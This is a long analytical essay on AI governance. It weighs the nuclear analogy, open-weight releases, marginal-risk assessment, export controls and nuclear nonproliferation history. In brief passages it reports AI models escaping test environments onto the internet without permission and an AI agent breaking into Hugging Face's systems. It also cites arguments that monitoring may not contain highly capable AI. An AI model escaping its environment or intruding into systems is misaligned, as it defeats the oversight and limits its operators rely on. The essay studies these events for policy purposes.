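Thompson had written that a government which saw AI as abnormal might need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that were too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan say that he left the term vague, so they define it by three features. An extraordinary intervention is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred. It also limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal processes of government through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers. An intervention need not have all three features, but it needs a stronger justification the more of them it has, and also if a less restrictive policy could deal with the same risk.

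They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale. The June 2026 export control on Anthropic's strongest models came a month after their reply and seems to belong much higher. The executive branch imposed it on the developer rather than on anyone who had misused the models. They had warned that this sort of step would follow, although a single case doesn't show that governments will keep escalating.

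In the history Kapoor and Narayanan recount, officials overreached and then retreated. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also gave up most of its restrictions on encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans did, however, accept a large expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

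The second mark, that a rule burdens one party to stop another, is the weakest of the three because much ordinary regulation shares it. Chemists keep records of who buys certain medicines, and dealers in explosives check their customers, though neither has done anything wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better, which burdens those companies to stop somebody else. They could reply that screening is a light burden and that honest customers still get what they wanted. That would be a sound reply, but it depends on how heavy the burden is rather than on who bears it.

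### Resilience in cybersecurity and biosecurity

Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience instead. In their 2025 essay, they argue that nobody can reliably make a model refuse to help with harm, because harm depends on context the model lacks. A persuasive email may be marketing or the first step in a fraud, and the request for it looks the same in both cases. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and trained staff stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

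The best precedent for the normal-technology case comes from cybersecurity. The internet allowed worms to spread from computer to computer and do billions of dollars of damage. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Instead, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and got better at distributing repairs. Some of the testing tools were themselves dangerous. A fuzzer, for example, bombards a program with malformed input until something breaks, and finds flaws on a scale that no person could match. Developers published such tools freely, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test.

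Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this did not go smoothly. For a time attackers had the upper hand, teenagers could take major shopping sites offline, and government action might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most at risk. They recommend funding AI-assisted testing of those systems and extending bug bounties beyond technology companies' products. The precedent is limited, however, because a fuzzer finds a flaw but leaves a skilled person to exploit it, while some AI agents can now do both, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed two months after the reply appeared.

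On biosecurity, they argue that a would-be bioterrorist needs not only information but also materials, access to specialised equipment and the practical skills that laboratory workers learn by doing. Governments could act on those steps now by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and using AI to judge which new compounds are the riskiest. They could also ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. All of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

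These are sensible proposals, but most concern prevention rather than recovery. Screening DNA orders and tracking pathogens withholds an input from people who might misuse it, as uranium controls do. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved the chokepoint from the AI model to the laboratory, where they think it will work better. They may be right, though pathogens are harder to withhold than uranium. The record in cybersecurity doesn't carry over easily to biosecurity either, since a software company can patch millions of machines overnight and nobody can do that for human bodies.

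### Attackers do not wait for slow adoption

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do damage straight away, without waiting for firms and agencies to adopt the technology. This may be the most important point in the reply. Their argument about jobs depends on how fast firms change, while their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

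The 2025 essay had already discussed misuse separately, but it also claimed more broadly that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of technical progress has little direct bearing on its effects. Readers could easily take slow diffusion as a general reassurance. After the concession, it is reassuring only about harms that need wide use, such as mass unemployment or accidents with commercial products. Figures on working hours do not indicate whether a small group could use a frontier model to attack a power grid. This part of the normal-technology argument therefore does not refute the second of the four conclusions that people draw from the nuclear comparison, that a few sites or users could do great harm without wide adoption.

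Slow diffusion may make misuse more dangerous. Criminals can start using a new model the day they get it, but a hospital must first find the money, choose a supplier, satisfy its lawyers and train its staff. If institutions take decades to absorb AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many will be slow to adopt AI defences too. The badly defended organisations they list are mostly slow adopters. This strengthens both their call for public investment in resilience and the case for holding back the most dangerous capabilities while that investment takes effect.

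### Continuous strategic value

In a June 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for AI. Two of their three objections overlap with those of Narayanan and Kapoor. They say AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas the most important use of fission has been the bomb. They also say AI lacks an excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can keep from others. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

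Horowitz and Kahn's third objection is new. The strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even an old, crude bomb changes how every other state treats its owner. That is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and combustion engines instead rises with their quality and with how well a military uses them. They put AI in this second group, since last year's model is still useful to a state but less useful than this year's.

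The contrast is a little too sharp, since Washington and Moscow would hardly have built tens of thousands of warheads if the first had been enough. But the difference is real and matters for policy. Nuclear nonproliferation has a clear event to prevent, a new state's first bomb. If AI's value is continuous, there is no such event, and a treaty has to set a threshold somewhere along the scale. Deterrence by sabotage faces the same difficulty.

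If AI's value is continuous, that also favours export controls, because a rival with fewer or worse chips has weaker AI for as long as the shortage lasts. Even a leaky control can then be worth having. If the value were binary, delaying a rival would be worth a great deal until the rival succeeded and much less afterwards. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say the question is how to use it. Amodei could accept nearly all of this and still want to deny China the chips.

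The argument also concerns competing states and applies poorly to terrorists. A group that wants to release a pathogen gains nothing from having a better model than its rivals. It needs one good enough for the job, so a model's value to it may well be close to all or nothing. Horowitz and Kahn treat this danger briefly, saying it deserves to be taken seriously but may be hypothetical. They also concede that superintelligence, which they call ambiguous and unproven, could give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI's strategic value binary. Hendrycks and colleagues build their case on that possibility.

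For governance, Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The FDA keeps new drugs off the market until their makers have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. This power is precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's first criterion, so people who reject the nuclear comparison can still disagree widely about how strict the rules should be.

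### Which premises the replies attack

None of the three replies devotes much space to the claims that the techniques are widely known and that rivals catch up quickly. Thompson challenges the confidence that society can prepare. In April 2026, after Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos model too good at hacking for general release, he wrote that the industry was moving from speed to "paranoid caution". According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his later essay, he thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and he expects it to become dangerous in many fields quickly. He remarks that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, but he takes seriously the prospect of AI models that build better models.

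Surprise is a serious problem for resilience, since a hospital cannot prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. It is also a problem for restriction, since a regulator cannot block a model for an ability that nobody has found. Surprise is a reason to allow time for testing before release, which Kapoor and Narayanan count among the milder interventions. Thompson's argument also doesn't weaken their doubts about enforcement, since a technology can be abnormal and still be impossible to contain.

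In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project first attacks the slow-diffusion premise, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. While hospitals deliberated over approved prediction tools, doctors started using ChatGPT, and one survey found 76 per cent of them using it for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in the Project's forecast are the AI companies, the government and the military, and a company needs no outside permission to use its newest model for AI research. The Project also denies that controls such as monitoring and restricted access will contain AI that is much more capable than people. It says ordinary security measures work against ordinary criminals, but an organisation facing a hostile intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. Similarly, it would matter whether the AI systems used for defence were trustworthy.

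The AI Futures Project is also the only one of the three to directly challenge the argument about a single point of failure. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The example fits a shock that calls for a quick central response, such as switching off a dangerous service. It does not fit a leak, because there is then no service to switch off, and the worms of the 2000s are a better guide. The two sides are preparing for different failures, and both could happen. The AI Futures Project also says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. It describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "75% allies" and supports many of the same measures, including transparency rules, whistleblower protection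 and incident reporting.

A third reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) by the Substack writer oliviahelens, disputes the inference from slow adoption to normality. Oliviahelens argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and that a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any before it. The most concrete example is biological. AI could cause a catastrophe without acting on its own, just by reducing the skill needed to design and make a pathogen. Oliviahelens says that frontier models already give meaningful help with this, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that materials, equipment and practical skill remain the harder barriers. Evidence could settle this disagreement. Oliviahelens accepts, however, that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could survive all these criticisms.

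At a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay also acknowledges that some of its recommendations, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and it advises governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can reverse most of these decisions, such as how many regulators to have or whether to subsidise competition, but it cannot undo the release of models whose weights are already public.

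## The case made by advocates of open models

Narayanan and Kapoor advise some caution about open releases. Others defend such releases more strongly, for reasons that would hold even if AI spread through the economy quickly. These advocates include Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when it released its Llama models; and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, defends both open models and the sale of the chips that run them.

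According to TubeGraph's notes on a podcast interview, Howard compares a raw model to a pen, a calculator or the internet. He says nobody can guarantee that such a model is safe in itself, because users can adapt it to almost any purpose. On this view, the law should regulate what people do with a model, just as it punishes forgery without restricting pens. The comparison is less convincing for agents that can break into computer systems themselves than it was when models mostly produced text.

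Howard's larger worry is who would keep access. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people in control. LeCun has similarly argued that if people come to learn most things through AI assistants, a few companies should not control all of those assistants.

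A serious objection to borrowing nuclear policy for AI is that a monopoly on the best general-purpose models could give its holder influence over how people write, trade and do research. A government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons gains the power to destroy, but little say over these activities.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay from Meta, Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same holds for cybersecurity. He argues that safety should come from a balance of power, because people's values conflict and no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone.

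The courtroom suits Zuckerberg's argument because a trial has two sides, a judge and rules. Cyberattacks have no judge, but defenders can use the same model to repair their systems, while a pathogen's victims have no similarly quick remedy. Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risk separately and calls for humility. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. But Aum Shinrikyo was not after money, and attacks may have been rare partly because they were difficult, and AI might make them easier.

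### Defenders, and the companies that speak for them

Advocates of open models made their most organised appeal on 24 July 2026, when 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the best in the world, and officials in Washington were discussing restrictions, according to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("Victory of open weights").

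The signatories argue that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, that thieves can steal it, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Kommersant reports that new American testing rules of 4 August covered only closed frontier models and exempted open ones, including foreign ones.

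In his essay, Zuckerberg says that companies dealing with incidents like the one at Hugging Face used open models to patch their systems. The Hugging Face incident also supports the claim that closed models are not automatically safe, since the agent that broke in belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its weights private. But a company can shut down an agent running on its own servers, which is not possible when an attacker has the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

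Zuckerberg also expects defenders to get more out of the same model than criminals because they will have more computing power. That advantage lasts only while governments and large companies hold most of the chips, so his balance of power depends on fairly concentrated computing power. He would have developers give governments unfinished versions of new models so that engineers could fix vulnerable systems early. Anthropic had a similar purpose when it withheld Mythos while selected companies repaired their software, but Zuckerberg does not want the head start for defenders to delay public access much.

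Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. AI News points out that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing when customers have more models to run, no matter who made them. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 startups wrote separately to the White House because they depend on foreign open models that cost less than access to closed ones. Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and proposed tighter chip controls, action against companies that train models on rivals' outputs at industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. AI Central notes that the first two proposals would protect the investment of companies like his.

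OpenAI, which also sells access to closed models, signed within days. Meta's own record is mixed. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta had declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model on safety grounds. In August, it promised to open a version of the model.

### Huang's answer to the atomic bomb

Amodei's remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea likens a chip company to an arms dealer, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has rejected it more than once. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he told students at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his own family, but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that computing power was more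 like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said the same logic would apply to memory chips or electricity.

The popularity of graphics cards shows that owning one is harmless, but it is little evidence that selling a rival enough of them to fill a data centre is safe. Uranium has civilian buyers too, but utilities import low-enriched fuel under international inspection, so civilian use alone does not show that a product needs no export conditions.

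Huang also argued that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Mythos. He said Anthropic had used "fairly mundane capacity", and that a country with abundant energy could make up for older chips by using more of them. If he is right, export controls cannot prevent a Chinese equivalent. Patel later objected that the danger did not depend on a threshold, because each additional chip would help China train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang answered that any additional sales would benefit the American technology industry, which does not address Patel's objection. Huang also says the United States should always have more computing power. His estimate of Chinese capacity should be checked independently, since his company would make the sales.

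### Encryption as a precedent

In the 1990s the American government put strong encryption on the same control list as weapons, so the law treated some software publishers as arms dealers. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a longer key gives an eavesdropper more possibilities to try. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits, so Netscape made a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. A 40-bit key allows about a trillion combinations, and in 1995 a researcher in France searched through them in about eight days using idle computers.

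In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators opened a criminal case against him under the Arms Export Control Act and dropped it in 1996 without charges. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Zimmermann's supporters published PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned a later edition back into computers. Officials also proposed "backdoors" that would let the government read private messages.

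Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say court rulings and executive action ended most of the controls on encryption. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys left over from the policy, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections.

Encryption is a better precedent than uranium for enforcing restrictions on open models. A published model, like the encryption program PGP, is a file that anyone can copy. Foreign developers offer alternatives, and the restrictions would mostly bind honest users, some of whom need the software for their own protection.

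The encryption analogy is a worse guide to the possible harm. Encryption can hide a criminal's plans but cannot carry them out, and the police had other ways to investigate. A capable model can help plan an attack and do part of the work. One good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model needs a large training run, so a government that cannot stop copying might still limit how many developers produce new models. The legal precedent may not fully apply to models either. In a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, judges reasoned that source code is a form of speech because programmers read and write it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read model weights in that way.

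### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether a model resembles a pen, a bomb or PGP can go on indefinitely. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a more direct test. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. For an open model, the comparison may be with a web search, older software or a closed model. Their method, which borrows from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats, has six steps. They tried it on two kinds of misuse:

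| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the people behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools and need only one flaw | People have long made such images with photo editors and face-swapping tools |
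| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of success with open models | Many real cases, and non-experts can now do it |
| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, because AI also helps defenders | With difficulty, because the models run on phones and laptops |
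| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. Both models are equally open, so the difference comes from the threat and the available defences. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six omitted or only partly completed some of the steps. These gaps meant the studies could not establish an increased risk on their own, though they did not prove the studies wrong.

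The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024. It relied on the assumption in the sixth step, and by April 2026 Anthropic was saying that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. Mythos is a closed model, so this does not show that open models have become dangerous. But anyone who publishes a model of similar ability would have to repeat the analysis rather than cite the old result.

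The idea spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, set out the six steps for people designing open releases. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information from a search engine, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. That baseline is reasonable for a model that answers questions but poor for an agent, because a search engine does not carry out tasks. Advocates have applied similar reasoning to closed models. In June 2026 a group including representatives of Adobe and Nvidia asked the US government to lift its export order on Anthropic's models, arguing in part that other leading and open-source systems could do similar things, the news agency UNB reported.

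The most detailed recent version of this case is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese open-weight developer. They propose matching precautions to how a new model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simple evaluation. They add that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

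Tse and colleagues also warn that when releases are judged by marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If every developer compares its model with those already public, only the first to publish a dangerous capability has much to justify. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

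### A decision that cannot be taken back

The strongest reply to the advocates is that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them after release. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, as do the signatories of the July letter. Access rules help little once copies circulate. Meta gave only selected users the first LLaMA model in 2023, but its weights soon became available to almost anyone. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies or cut off someone who abuses them. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards.

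Open-source software is a weaker precedent for open models than Zuckerberg suggests. He says it has proved more secure partly because people can easily upgrade to the safest version. That protects users who upgrade, but an attacker can keep using the old model.

Advocates answer that open models should be compared with closed models as they really are. A company can be hacked or fail to notice abuse, and a stolen copy is just as permanent as a published one. That is a good reason to test and secure closed models, although publishing a model guarantees that outsiders will have copies, while theft may never happen. Advocates can also argue that if a comparable model is already public, withholding another adds little safety and gives up benefits such as letting hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and letting outside researchers examine the model's internal workings.

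Some open-model developers go further and accept limits on release. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crossed certain "red lines", and would set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones. They also recommend removing hazardous material from the training data, because a model cannot be made to recall what it never learned, but they do not regard this as a complete defence. Meta says its independent board will approve the safety criteria for its releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

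These developers hold a position close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who would ban the release of models with an expert virologist's skills. The signatories of the July letter have not named a comparable limit. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard that suits products their makers can recall. Published weights cannot be recalled, so proof that a model had caused harm could only inform decisions about later models.

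## Nuclear-policy scholars who think the comparison makes AI look too easy to govern

The signatories of Nvidia's July letter want rules to follow demonstrated harm. Nuclear rules roughly did, since governments began to discuss international control of atomic weapons only after two atomic bombs had destroyed cities. Several people who study nuclear policy also distrust the comparison with AI, but for nearly the opposite reason to Huang or to Kapoor and Narayanan. They accept that AI may be very dangerous, but object that the comparison makes nuclear governance look better than it has been and suggests that governments could repeat its success with a technology that is harder to control.

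Two experts set out this view in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, in an article that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian. They note that AI executives are fond of nuclear history. Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to the Manhattan Project physicist Leo Szilard. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips.

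The nuclear comparison is appealing because the NPT has been in force since 1970, nearly every state belongs to it, few states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war for 81 years. The Foreign Affairs writers think that people who borrow from this record misread how it came about and overlook what would make AI harder to govern.

### Private developers and copies

Governments commissioned and paid for the first nuclear weapons, and they still hold all nuclear weapons. Private companies build frontier AI to sell it, and they move faster than regulators. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that in 2023 firms produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two. Washington and Moscow owned the warheads they bargained over, whereas a president who signed an AI treaty would be making promises about companies the government does not run.

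The June 2026 export control on Anthropic's models showed that he would not be powerless. But Sherman (2026) warns in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods, which fits the history of encryption.

These scholars think the comparison makes AI look too easy to govern in large part because model weights can be copied. To help another country build a bomb, a government has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, and Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies watch for this. The recipient then needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver the weapon. A file of model weights can be copied without moving any of these things, and the recipient can use it without a delivery system.

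Klyman and Piliero also argue that even companies that keep their models closed can offer few assurances, because safeguards are cheap to remove. That goes too far, because a company that keeps its weights private decides who may retrain the model and on what data.

Nuclear negotiators could also draw a line between peaceful and military work. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner usually gets fuel for power reactors in exchange for not enriching uranium itself. Klyman and Piliero say AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They make the nuclear line sound clearer than it is. Some countries reprocess plutonium for civilian fuel, and India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Still, inspectors can measure how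 far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody has a comparable measurement for a general-purpose model.

### One person's decision

Gibbons compares the people who make decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. An American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, so no one else has to consent. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit this authority for first use, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful on this point because the head of an AI company can also make a decision that eventually harms millions of people.

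A nuclear launch and a model release differ in what follows the decision. A launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes the Foreign Affairs writers, who find no nuclear counterpart to publicly releasing a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Requiring a second signature would therefore do more for nuclear safety than for AI safety. It could stop a reckless launch or a reckless release, but after a careful release, millions of people could still use the model without anyone's signature.

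Nuclear weapons also carry locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without a code. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wants "the permissive action link for AI". The idea is attractive, and rivals might well share such a lock, but a warhead stays in military custody and nobody has custody of a model's weights once they are published.

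Gibbons also objects to treating AI development as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme, devoted to "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The original project had one customer, one product and a clear end point, and the government controlled the result from the start. A state that funded a similar AI programme would have to decide what counted as finishing and would still face private competitors at home. Gibbons would rather give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would take away that space and time.

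### The nuclear record

The Foreign Affairs writers argue that treaties and inspectors get credit for much that other causes achieved. They go through states that wanted a bomb, or might have:

| Outcome | States | Main cause they give |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up under outside pressure | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya | American pressure, joined by Britain in Libya's case; South Korea and Taiwan also received promises of protection and access to markets |
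| Lost their programmes to air strikes | Iraq, Syria | Israeli attacks |
| Gave up for domestic reasons | Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa | Cost in Sweden and Switzerland, a return to democracy in Argentina and Brazil, the end of apartheid in South Africa, which dismantled six warheads |
| Built weapons | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Determined governments that could withstand pressure |

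China and France already had nuclear weapons when the NPT came into force, and they did not join until 1992.

The table needs two qualifications. Israel's 1981 strike destroyed an Iraqi reactor, but Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret, and its programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Of the four states that built weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it in 2003, before its first test. The NPT's worst weakness was that the most determined states could stay outside it, and an AI treaty would have the same weakness if a major developer's government refused to join.

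The details of past crises make the absence of nuclear war look less secure. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

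In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming missile with its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence institution, says that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain without Petrov's decision. That is a guess, since his superiors might have doubted the alert too. Nuclear risk is also ongoing. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons.

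### What an imperfect regime achieved

Other scholars draw more encouragement from the same history. Allison (2024), a Harvard political scientist who wrote with Henry Kissinger about AI arms control, finds it "instructive" to look at how strategists managed nuclear weapons. The best evidence for this view is that the weapons spread more slowly than expected. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have them within about a decade, but more than 60 years later only nine do.

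Kennedy was warning of what would happen if his efforts failed, so his number was never a neutral forecast. But it was not absurd, because if the ten states in the table that stopped had all gone ahead, there would now be 19 nuclear powers, within his range. Even if American pressure did most to stop them, the treaty helped by giving Washington an agreed rule to enforce and inspectors to report breaches. A regime can fail in some cases and still be very valuable, and critics who list its failures have not shown that the world would have done as well without it.

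The lesson for AI depends on whether the same causes would apply. Cost is the least promising. Sweden and Switzerland gave up nuclear weapons, which were expensive and would have earned them nothing, whereas a country that gave up frontier AI would be giving up a profitable industry. Guarantees look more promising. South Korea could live without a bomb because the United States promised to defend it, and an ally might similarly forgo its own frontier models in return for reliable access to American ones. But the ally would have to trust that access would continue, and Washington's order to Anthropic to cut off access to two models is a reason to doubt it.

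Nuclear negotiators also had more time. The NPT entered into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb, and only a handful of states had built weapons by then. Open models are already close behind the frontier, so if an AI treaty took as long, the technology would have spread well before the treaty took effect.

The greatest difference is what happens when the regime fails. Four new nuclear powers were a serious failure but not a catastrophe, because deterrence gave each of them a strong reason not to use its weapons. Nine holders instead of 19 is a good result when all nine can be deterred. If the aim is to limit an arms race between the United States and China, an imperfect AI regime could be worth having for the same reason. It would be worth much less against terrorists, who are harder to deter, since a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The nuclear record therefore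 offers some hope for agreements between governments, but hardly any for keeping a model away from every dangerous individual once copies exist.

### Governing without a Hiroshima

The critics' other worry is political. The Foreign Affairs writers say AI has had no moment like the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to turn fear into action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington but were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage, so the writers doubt they can sustain support for lasting oversight. Klyman and Piliero also call nuclear governance a response to the destruction of the two cities, and hope policymakers will not need a similar catastrophe before they regulate AI.

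The Cuban missile crisis, a near miss, seems to have moved the superpowers toward agreement more quickly than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had. The first attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan, came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed, and the two countries then built thousands of warheads. In 1963, within a year of the Cuban crisis, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. That is mildly good news for AI, because a frightening incident might be enough to prompt agreement without mass deaths. But the Cuban crisis was frightening partly because everyone had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima, and nobody has seen a comparable AI disaster.

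AI might also do its damage without any single moment to react to, which is why the CISAC essay compares it to nuclear winter. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin distant harvests, so a nuclear war could starve countries that nobody had attacked. The essay likens this to the way disinformation, polarising algorithms and mass-produced fake media spread through societies. It warns that treating AI as a sudden attack would revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. The comparison fits harm that spreads through connected systems, but it fits the causes less well. A nuclear winter begins with a war that governments can try to prevent, whereas the harms in the essay come from many small decisions, which makes them harder to govern by treaty than a bomb. The comparison also does not rule out a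 sudden AI catastrophe.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth argues that even gloomy Cold War images may be too optimistic about AI. Robert Oppenheimer compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle. Strategists paired his image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Players who meet repeatedly can still learn to cooperate, which is how Kluth thinks deterrence became stable. For AI he prefers Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither does.

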